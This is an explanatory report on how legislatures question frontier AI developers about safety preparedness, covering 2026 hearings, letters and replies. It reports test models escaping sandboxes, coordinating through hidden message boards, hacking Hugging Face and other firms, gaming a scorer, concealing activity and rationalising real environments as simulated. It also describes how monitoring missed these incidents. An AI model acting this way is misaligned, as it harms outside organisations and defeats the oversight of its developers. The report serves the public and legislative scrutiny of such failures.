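# How legislatures examine frontier AI developers' safety preparedness and accountability

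## What does it mean for a legislature to examine an AI developer?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable yet built. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, discuss a medical case or look for flaws in a computer network, whereas older AI tools did a single job. Committees of the US Congress have questioned such companies since 2023, and in October 2026 a committee of the UK House of Commons opened a long-term inquiry into them.

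Much of the questioning concerns preparedness, meaning what a developer has in place before a more capable system exists. The most advanced such system would be superintelligence, a possible AI system that outperforms humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that people still disagree about whether anyone can build one and whether anyone could then control it. Most of the questions legislators asked in the second half of 2026 were prompted by models under test breaking into the computers of real organisations. Four developers had to explain how that could happen.

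### The incidents of 2026

Nearly all of the incidents took place during cybersecurity evaluations, in which developers measure how well a model can attack computers to decide what safeguards the released version will need. A common exercise is "capture the flag", in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine. Developers run these tests with some safeguards off because they learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to attack. They normally use a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep the model's actions from affecting the outside world. The models work as agents, carrying out long chains of actions without a person approving each step.

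The largest case began at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in training runs were leaving messages for one another from 12 May and reaching the internet from 26 May, though the company had enabled neither in those settings. One internal team saw some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not know about the agents' message board. They fixed the faults they could see, and testing resumed. Within days the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. From 10 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

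Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were behind it. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, its staff connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, nonetheless praised OpenAI's help with the clean-up, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He added that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

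OpenAI let outsiders look at part of the record. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work on the company's premises. Wijk and Cotra belong to METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from AI models, and Greenblatt to Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and some 700 joined the attack. The reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the right answer, and that its scorer never ran the check they were trying to defeat.

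OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and named four patterns behind the behaviour: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting at tasks that looked impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Two details of the case matter to legislators. First, the model chiefly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that took effect only at release would not have covered it. A developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. Second, the outside investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited what they could examine. Greenblatt lists the questions it excluded, among them whether the safeguards worked, how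 far the intrusion went, and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. On those questions, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account. Even the findings on questions the investigators could examine have been reported imprecisely. In a briefing, Rough correctly states that the agents "took steps to conceal their activity", but the investigators found that the concealment was mostly aimed at the scorer and that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

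Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. On 4 August the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models with developers' voluntary cooperation, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during AISI's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

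A fourth incident in Anthropic's own evaluations, dating from January, became public on 9 September. Anthropic had missed it when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts, and staff found it while gathering records for METR. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures. An outside firm's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the models appeared to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. By September Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It now found recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to explain away evidence that the surroundings were real. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package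 in a public software repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. When researchers re-ran the episode with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model behaved almost the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment or coordination between agents, and it agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic would have given the July explanation in good faith to a committee that asked in August, and the committee would have had to discard it a month later.

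Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). An outside testing firm, Irregular, ran the evaluations in both cases, and the models had internet access that they should not have had. Gemini's exercise involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and the model stopped once there were signs that it had reached real businesses. Irregular said that it told the relevant developers in late July. Google contacted the affected companies but judged that the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says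 its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported the story.

These cases differ, though politicians tended to speak of them as one thing. Reuters separates the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the OpenAI case, where the model exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet. A better checklist might have prevented the configuration errors, but it would have done much less against agents that look for weaknesses nobody has listed.

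### What preparedness consists of

Preparedness begins with risk limits. A developer names in advance a level of capability it would consider dangerous and states what it will do when a model reaches it, usually in a published policy called a safety framework. These limits are less useful when it is hard to tell whether a model has reached them. For example, Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for models that can automate AI research, which is relevant to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

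Developers try to predict how a model will behave by testing it. Before the summer, Anthropic had never given its models a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how far a simulation predicts real-world conduct.

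Security and containment overlap but have different purposes. Security protects the developer's own systems, above all the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone who copies the weights has the model. OpenAI tightened access to its weights after July. Containment keeps a model under test from acting on the outside world. For this, OpenAI built more isolated sandboxes and restricted internet access, while Anthropic set conditions that outside testing firms must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards.

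A developer also needs a way to stop a model that has escaped containment. OpenAI began halting the test runs on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. It later quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs. A developer can only stop a problem it has noticed, and monitoring can fail in unexpected ways. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of its incidents, one type missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

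Finally, legislatures examine a developer's incident plans, including whom it tells, how soon, and what help it offers. When Google handled the Gemini break-ins, for example, its plan covered the victims but not the public.

### The company and the government

A legislature can examine what a company does or what rules a government has or hasn't made, and the same event can raise both kinds of questions. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg released by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), the senator asked questions that only Meta could answer: who at the company may approve running a model with reduced safeguards, whether staff watched the tests in real time, and what other behaviour, including resistance to shutdown, the company expects from more capable models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the UK's AI minister about the Hugging Face break-in and the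 government's rules. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked what reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from developers are still enough.

In Britain the second set is the more awkward. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but Rough records that the Labour government had introduced no such bill by October 2026. It had taken powers to make some AI safety regulations, chiefly about illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, explained the reasoning in an April 2026 written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AI has so many applications that the vast majority of systems should be regulated at the point of use (Narayan, 2026). That makes sense for a hospital diagnostic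 tool, which a health regulator can judge. It does little to address the Hugging Face break-in, because the model responsible had no customers and no point of use.

A governance gap is a risk that no one has a legal duty to act on or a legal power to intervene in. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, and several closely match the parts of preparedness: no definition of acceptable risk, weak controls on internal deployment and containment, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to halt a deployment. AISI does not fill these gaps because it is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee it access to models before release.

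Some committees question developers and ministers at the same sitting. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, for example, questioned Microsoft and Meta and then the minister in one afternoon.

### The tools

A UK select committee is a cross-party group of members that examines a subject or the work of a government department. It can recommend changes in the law but does not normally draft them. A US congressional committee also writes and amends bills in its field. Its chair comes from the majority party, and it can back its requests with a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents.

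The best-known tool is the hearing, where witnesses answer aloud and members can follow up. Americans call the answers testimony and the British call them oral evidence. Its advantage is that members can confront witnesses with what others have said. On 13 October 2026, the Commons business committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety, then put their accounts to representatives of four developers. AISI and senior officials gave evidence afterwards, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

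Written questions take less effort and are easier to deflect. In the UK, individual members use them to question ministers, so they reach a company only indirectly. In January 2026, one member asked whether AISI had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had Google's Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models under test.

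A letter with a deadline suits requests for detail that no witness could remember. On 7 August Senator Blunt Rochester gave Meta until 7 September to supply, among other things, a time-stamped account of the incident and complete transcripts of the test runs. Onwurah gave the minister two weeks and told him that she intended to publish his response. Legislators can also send letters without a committee's backing. On 10 August House Democrats sent one to OpenAI with 29 signatures and another to Anthropic with 22 (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). They also called for hearings, which they could not convene themselves as the minority party. A prompt reply may contain very little information. When the chair of the Commons business committee wrote to the AI minister on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation, the minister replied within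 a week (Narayan, 2026). He enclosed a newspaper article he had written and said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

In a closed briefing, members hear privately what a company or an agency will not say in public, such as the details of an unrepaired security flaw, but they generally cannot quote it afterwards. One parliamentary report on British technology suggested that the government could share plans that ministers thought too sensitive to publish in confidence with Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*.

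An inquiry usually ends in a report, which sets out the evidence and makes recommendations. The business committee published its first report on 18 November, five weeks after the opening hearing, and plans to keep the inquiry open to return to unanswered questions. UK committees address their reports mainly to ministers. For example, the government has two months to respond to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), but the developers whose conduct the report discusses need not reply.

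## What has Congress asked developers, and how have their answers changed since 2023?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023, less than six months after the company released ChatGPT. He appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises the AI industry. The senators mostly asked how to control the technology. Altman proposed an American or global licensing agency for powerful AI systems, which could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control, with independent experts auditing the results. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", he said.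 The policy analyst Peter Wildeford later compared these words with Altman's 2025 testimony, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023 with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. He warned that within two or three years AI might supply the knowledge that most people would need, and now lack, to carry out a large biological attack. Like Altman, he asked Congress to require that new models pass safety tests before release, including some run by outsiders and government experts.

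The Information called the senators "surprisingly up-to-date" and reported that they had stumped Amodei on his company's relationship with Google. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, raised the working conditions of Kenyan workers who had helped OpenAI build a safety filter. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, asked about safety brakes for AutoGPT, an early AI agent that people used for chores such as market research. AutoGPT was a novelty in 2023, and it was about three years before anyone had to explain why hundreds of agents had attacked a real company.

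Later that year the Senate moved much of the discussion into private meetings. At its AI Insight Forums, senators asked technology executives what rules they could accept, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. A bipartisan working group then recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) notes that Congress did little to follow up.

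Some senators took a different approach in 2024, after press reports about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. In a letter posted by Sen. Schatz's office, they asked what the company was doing to meet its public safety commitments, how it measured its own progress, and how it dealt with cybersecurity threats. They had no federal rules to hold OpenAI to, so they used its own promises as the standard. House Democrats did the same in 2026, when there was much more to ask about.

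### Altman's change of position

When Altman returned on 8 May 2025, Republicans controlled the Senate. He testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, alongside Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Axios reported that all four pressed for minimal regulation and as much government support as possible. The senators were now mainly concerned with staying ahead of China, and many of their questions were about chips, electricity and exports.

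The mood was clearest when Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked about the Terminator films and then asked each witness to say in five words or fewer what the government should do to win the AI race. Smith's answer began with "More electricians", and Su asked for "Policies to help us run faster in the innovation race". Mowshowitz's account of the hearing is openly satirical but marks the verbatim quotations. He found almost no mention of catastrophic risk and none of risks to human survival.

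A few senators did ask about safety. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, should set standards for AI. Intrator said yes twice, and Altman was lukewarm. When Amy Klobuchar asked Altman whether he agreed with regulation based on the level of risk, he said, "That makes a lot of sense to me." John Hickenlooper asked Altman whether he had considered independent safety evaluations and, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Altman said that OpenAI already used them. Cruz opposed even guidelines, saying that "standards is a code word for regulation".

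Senators also asked Altman how a licensing process like the one he endorsed in 2023 would help the United States win a global race. He replied that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*.

| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | An agency should license powerful systems and be able to withdraw the licence | Requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" |
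| Standards | The agency should enforce safety standards | On standards from NIST: "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." |
| What he feared | The technology could "go quite wrong" | Policy could "go too far and have really bad consequences" |

At the hearing, Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said that nobody in the room was proposing European-style pre-approval and asked whether the industry could regulate itself. Altman answered, "No, I think some policy is good", but said he had become more afraid that it could go too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". He did not say in that answer what he had learned. He added that people want to use products that are generally safe, and that airline passengers expect to trust a plane without testing it themselves. The comparison is odd because an aircraft maker needs government certification before its planes can carry passengers.

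Others attributed the change to politics. Mowshowitz's main guess was that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood in Washington, which had changed greatly in two years. Tech Brew reported that governments and companies had talked less about danger since the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how close its models were to American ones, and that even AI safety groups had begun to frame their arguments in terms of national security.

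The political explanation is stronger because Microsoft changed its position too, which something Altman had personally learned would not explain. Microsoft had also endorsed licensing in 2023, but by 2025 its president, again in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, was telling senators how important it was to avoid pre-approval. Altman's answer may still be partly true, since a person can come to think that a licensing agency would be slow or badly run, and he never claimed in 2025 that there should be no rules.

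OpenAI's position has since changed again. In June 2026, Altman told members of Congress to fund AI testing rather than require approval of models, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company had said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (Business Standard, 2026). This is again consistent with OpenAI adjusting to its audience, but its models' break-in at another firm also gave it an honest reason to reconsider.

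The new position differs from that of 2023 because a company can be legally required to test its models and publish the results without needing anyone's permission to release them. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had built its proposal around requirements it says it already meets, and that a political fund financed by OpenAI's president was meanwhile spending money to oppose state regulation. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that both companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The proposal may still be a good one, but given that suspicion, a committee should ask which of the proposed duties would require OpenAI to do something it isn't doing now.

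### From the end of 2025 to the spring of 2026

In November 2025 the chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, Andrew Garbarino, and two subcommittee chairs asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about a cyberattack (Garbarino, Ogles and Brecheen, 2025). Anthropic had announced that attackers had used Claude in a large hacking campaign with little human involvement, and the suspects had links to China. The committee wanted Amodei to appear on 17 December with the heads of Google Cloud and Quantum Xchange, a security company, according to Gizmodo's *Congress Calls Anthropic CEO to Testify About AI Cyberattack Allegedly From China*. At that point the committee was concerned with people misusing models and had not yet taken up the harm a model might do while its own developer was testing it.

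On 3 March 2026 a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing with the title "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". "Safety" here meant fewer missed diagnoses and fewer accidents at work. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) lists four witnesses, and none came from a frontier developer:

- Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists
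- Damion Shelton, a co-founder of Agility Robotics
- Brittany Ng of Siemens, on AI in factories
- Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank

Ted Budd, the subcommittee's Republican chair, opened by warning that China was well placed to spread AI quickly, and he asked all four witnesses whether they would benefit from better access to government data. Shelton said that Chinese humanoid robots had security vulnerabilities and sent data to remote servers. Ng reported that industrial AI had halved machine downtime and urged the senators to treat it separately from consumer products. Muro pointed out that the United States had missed its 2019 goal of doubling spending on AI research. These are legitimate subjects for a committee responsible for manufacturing, but the Senate hearing on AI and safety, held four months before the Hugging Face attack, produced no answers on how developers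 test or contain their models.

In April the questions focused more on developers' own conduct. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Amodei on 2 April asking about leaks of Anthropic's source code and changes to its internal safety policies. He warned of possible national security risks, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026). US military and intelligence agencies were by then using AI tools like Anthropic's, so a company's internal policy had some public importance.

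Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to House Homeland Security Committee staff. New models with strong hacking skills prompted the briefings. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in stages to different groups of users. A committee aide told Axios (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*) that the briefings covered these models, their implications for critical infrastructure security, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it did so regularly.

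Garbarino said that such meetings help make sure "Congress is asking the right questions", and they may well do so. But the public has only the aide's short description, so it cannot compare what the two companies said in April with what happened in their test environments over the following months.

In a separate demonstration, committee members saw how jailbroken models, which users have manipulated into ignoring their safeguards, could be used to carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary", and Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said that "Congress is light years behind". The demonstration seems to have made more of an impression on these Republicans, whose party had favoured light regulation, than years of testimony about hypothetical dangers.

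### The letters of August 2026

The week after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, Cantwell raised it at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on AI and telecommunications networks. She argued that federal agencies, including the National Laboratories with their nuclear and biological experts, should lead the testing of frontier models. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University agreed, according to the committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. He said that voluntary self-certification by companies did not match the scale of the problem, and that people would not accept "paperwork being the response" to a serious danger in any other field.

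Ogles, who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, wrote to Altman on 31 July to request a briefing, which need not be public. In their letter, released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they said they were worried that OpenAI's models had overcome its controls and that the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". The committee's announcement, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026), said that the two members wanted to know how the models got round the safeguards and why nobody noticed sooner.

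On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters. In the first, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to arrange open hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would answer under oath and independent experts would also appear. The nineteen members who signed it wrote that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI, and raised the possible loss of millions of jobs as well as the security incidents.

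It was up to Johnson whether the hearings took place. Stanciuc reports that Johnson had met Altman in June and described the meeting as very good and productive. After the meeting, Johnson spoke of a "light touch" framework. He had heard OpenAI's case privately two months before Casar asked him to have it examined at public hearings.

Casar and Doris Matsui of California led the other two letters, which went to OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI letter has 29 signatures (Rep. Casar's office, 2026) and the Anthropic letter has 22 (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). All 22 also signed the OpenAI letter, so the two letters represent 29 people in total. The seven who signed only the OpenAI letter were Chris Deluzio, Paul Tonko, George Whitesides, Suhas Subramanyam, Angie Craig, Val Hoyle and Nanette Barragán. Rashida Tlaib and Eleanor Holmes Norton signed only the letter to the Speaker. Ramirez signed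 all three letters, ten days after her joint request with Ogles. Every signatory of the three letters was a Democrat.

The members asked OpenAI to release its logs of the incident and answer 23 numbered questions, many with several parts, by 24 August. OpenAI replied on 31 August, and two days later Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and listed nine points it had left unanswered. The table groups the original questions by subject and sets Casar's nine points beside them.

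| Subject and question numbers | What the members asked | Still missing, according to Casar |
|---|---|---|
| Course of the attack (1, 2, 5) | When each stage happened, which models did what, and when OpenAI could have stopped them | What became of the credentials and data that the models took |
| Motive and test design (12) | Why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and what their instructions, scoring and written reasoning show | The task prompt and the scoring incentives |
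| Warnings, monitoring and containment (6, 8, 9, 10) | Whether anyone had warned the company, how it watched the agents, and when it learned that models could get out of sandboxes | Reported cases of disconnected monitoring in earlier tests |
| Risk level and safeguards (11, 14, 22) | How OpenAI had classified the models under its safety framework, and which safeguards they ran with | The level, the date, who decided, and whether the required safeguards were in place |
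| Internal use and later models (3, 13, 15) | How often models inside the company had overstepped their permissions in the past year, and whether any had tried to influence later models | The number of such events, and how many OpenAI had disclosed |
| Other incidents and software flaws (4, 16, 17, 18) | How often models had reached the internet without permission, whom else they had affected, and what unknown flaws they had found | The number of unauthorised connections, and whether OpenAI had found every unauthorised action |
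| Reporting (21) | When staff must tell leaders, victims and governments, and whether they did so | Whether law enforcement or any agency had received information |
| Next steps (7, 19, 20) | Whether training had resumed, whether a related model was about to come out, and what would prevent a repeat | Any commitment on guardrails or on recursive self-improvement |
| Remaining unknowns (23) | What OpenAI still did not know about the incident | Not on his list |

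Some of these questions go well beyond the attack. The members asked which internal systems would let a compromised model affect the training or safety testing of a future one. They also cited a Reuters report that an agent had left notes on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints, and asked for every such case. These are practical questions about recursive self-improvement, because a developer that uses its models to help build their successors needs to know whether those models can tamper with the work.

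Question 22 was the most searching one on preparedness. The members said that in February 2026 OpenAI acknowledged it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy, a model's ability to pursue a goal over many steps without supervision, although it had promised nearly a year earlier to develop them. That same month, they said, OpenAI released a model it rated as high-risk for cybersecurity without certain safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, prescribed. OpenAI's stated reason was that the model lacked long-range autonomy. If the members' account is correct, OpenAI skipped a safeguard because a capability was absent, while admitting that it had no good way to measure that capability. The members asked what OpenAI would now do to comply with its framework. Casar's list of nine missing answers does not mention this question.

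The letter to Anthropic had 17 questions and the same deadline. Many of the questions were also the same, but the members adapted some to the testing firm Irregular's role. They asked whether Anthropic had checked Irregular's test environment, why Irregular had noticed nothing, and how close Claude had come to getting real money, which Anthropic said the model had "tried and failed" to do.

They also asked how Anthropic knew what its models had believed. The members noted that the published evidence for the company's July explanation seemed to be the models' written reasoning, and that Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had examined the models' internal workings or re-run the tests under changed conditions. Anthropic changed its mind in September, which justified the question.

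### What the companies replied

Anthropic met the deadline with a reply on 24 August that gave some new detail but did not include the logs. The company wrote that Mythos 5 had "correctly identified" that publishing its malicious package would be a real attack if the environment were real, and had then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Anthropic also told the members that the safeguards on its released products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents".

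Casar (2026) told Amodei on 2 September that Anthropic had failed to fully answer a majority of the questions. In his view, the most important omission was how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment, and whom the company had told. He said Anthropic had described follow-up experiments on what the models believed but had said little about the results, and had not explained its rules for reporting incidents to its leaders, to victims and to the government. He also said nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its assurance about released products without the logs.

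He also argued, more convincingly, that nothing in the reply suggested that Anthropic's own systems "would ever have caught these incidents". Anthropic began to search its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the earliest incident then known to it had gone unnoticed for about three months. He asked whether the company could say that the three cases were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic disclosed the January incident, which showed that they were not.

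OpenAI's reply came a week after the deadline, did not include the logs, and relied heavily on material that was already public. OpenAI cited a technical talk at Black Hat, a security conference, its own report of 26 August, the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports by Hugging Face and JFrog, a software company. It also told the members that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, work it had already described publicly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

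Casar's reply to Altman was sharper than his letter to Amodei. Six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators", he wrote, "is not public release". The investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' use of message boards from May and the reported compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. He also cited published reports that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company let the evaluations continue both times. He overstated one point by writing that agents had faked records and tried to alter logs to avoid detection, without mentioning that their main target was the scorer.

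Both companies wrote at length about incidents that were already public, but neither said how many had not been made public. OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote without describing or counting them. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold raw logs, which may contain stolen credentials or describe unfixed flaws, but those reasons do not apply to a number, a date or the name of the person who classified a model.

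The members also asked both companies to commit to guardrails that would guarantee no repetition, and asked whether the companies would pursue recursive self-improvement before such guardrails existed. Neither company responded to either request. Their silence on the guarantee is understandable, since no developer could honestly give one. However, each company knows whether it would pursue recursive self-improvement without those guardrails. A yes would have been awkward to put in writing to 29 members of Congress, but they would have learned something important from it.

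Rep. Casar asked both companies for full responses by 15 September. His office's press release, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), acknowledged that both had provided "some information" and linked to their replies, so anyone can check his complaints against them.

### September: both parties and the Senate

Outsiders soon gave senators reason to doubt that OpenAI's account was complete. The Next Web reported that two researchers searching the internet had found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki for two months without any monitoring system catching it. Six research groups then said that the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages. Casar had asked OpenAI whether it had identified every unauthorised action and how it could be sure. If these findings are right, OpenAI had either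 missed some or not disclosed them.

On 9 September, Sen. Blumenthal took this up in a letter to OpenAI from his office (2026), citing both the discovery of nearly 20,000 posts and reports that the company had dictated the terms of its outside audit. He said the audit covered one week, while Casar said it covered two and a half. By either count, investigators saw only part of an operation that had begun in May.

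Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI the next day. He had sat beside Blumenthal at the 2023 hearings and now chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He demanded internal communications, technical information and the reasoning behind the leadership's decisions by 1 October, and he accused the company of leaving important details out of its August report, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. He also asked, more bluntly than the House Democrats had, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" OpenAI had more reason to take his deadline seriously than Casar's because Hawley belonged to the majority and led a subcommittee.

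Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked Altman the same day to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information they could use to assess the risks of OpenAI's models. ABC News reported that an OpenAI spokesman answered both senators with one statement, which called the incident "an important moment for AI safety" and referred to the company's extensive investigation and detailed report. Hawley had just criticised that report for what it left out.

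The senators were also reacting to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He had left Anthropic that week, saying that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. Hawley quoted such warnings in his letter. In May 2025, senators had asked Altman how to speed up AI development. Sixteen months later, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Casar agreed to sponsor it in the House.

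Sanders also called a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on 16 September. The programme gave an hour to three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution in AI development; and Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The programme listed nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The Next Web contrasted this with the 2023 forums, where executives had been central.

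One advantage of leaving the companies out was that Cotra, who had no product to defend, could describe the agents' behaviour from their own records. But only a developer can explain why it let a test continue after an alert, and senators who hear only from its critics cannot question it about that decision. Hinton and Tegmark have also long argued for more caution, so the senators were not going to hear from anyone who thought the danger was exaggerated.

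Senators were alarmed that autumn but had not reached agreement. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that members of both parties on the Commerce Committee were negotiating over AI legislation in mid-September, and that OpenAI was the most supportive of the companies.

### The Congress that convenes in January 2027

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 elections. When they take over on 3 January 2027, they will have the power Casar lacked to call hearings and issue subpoenas. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, keep a running list of the technology investigations that members have promised. AI companies are one of its ten categories, and others include data centres, surveillance, Elon Musk's businesses, and ties between the industry and the White House. On 23 November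 the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging" investigation of the chip maker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Committees will have to divide their time between these subjects and questions about containment and internal deployment.

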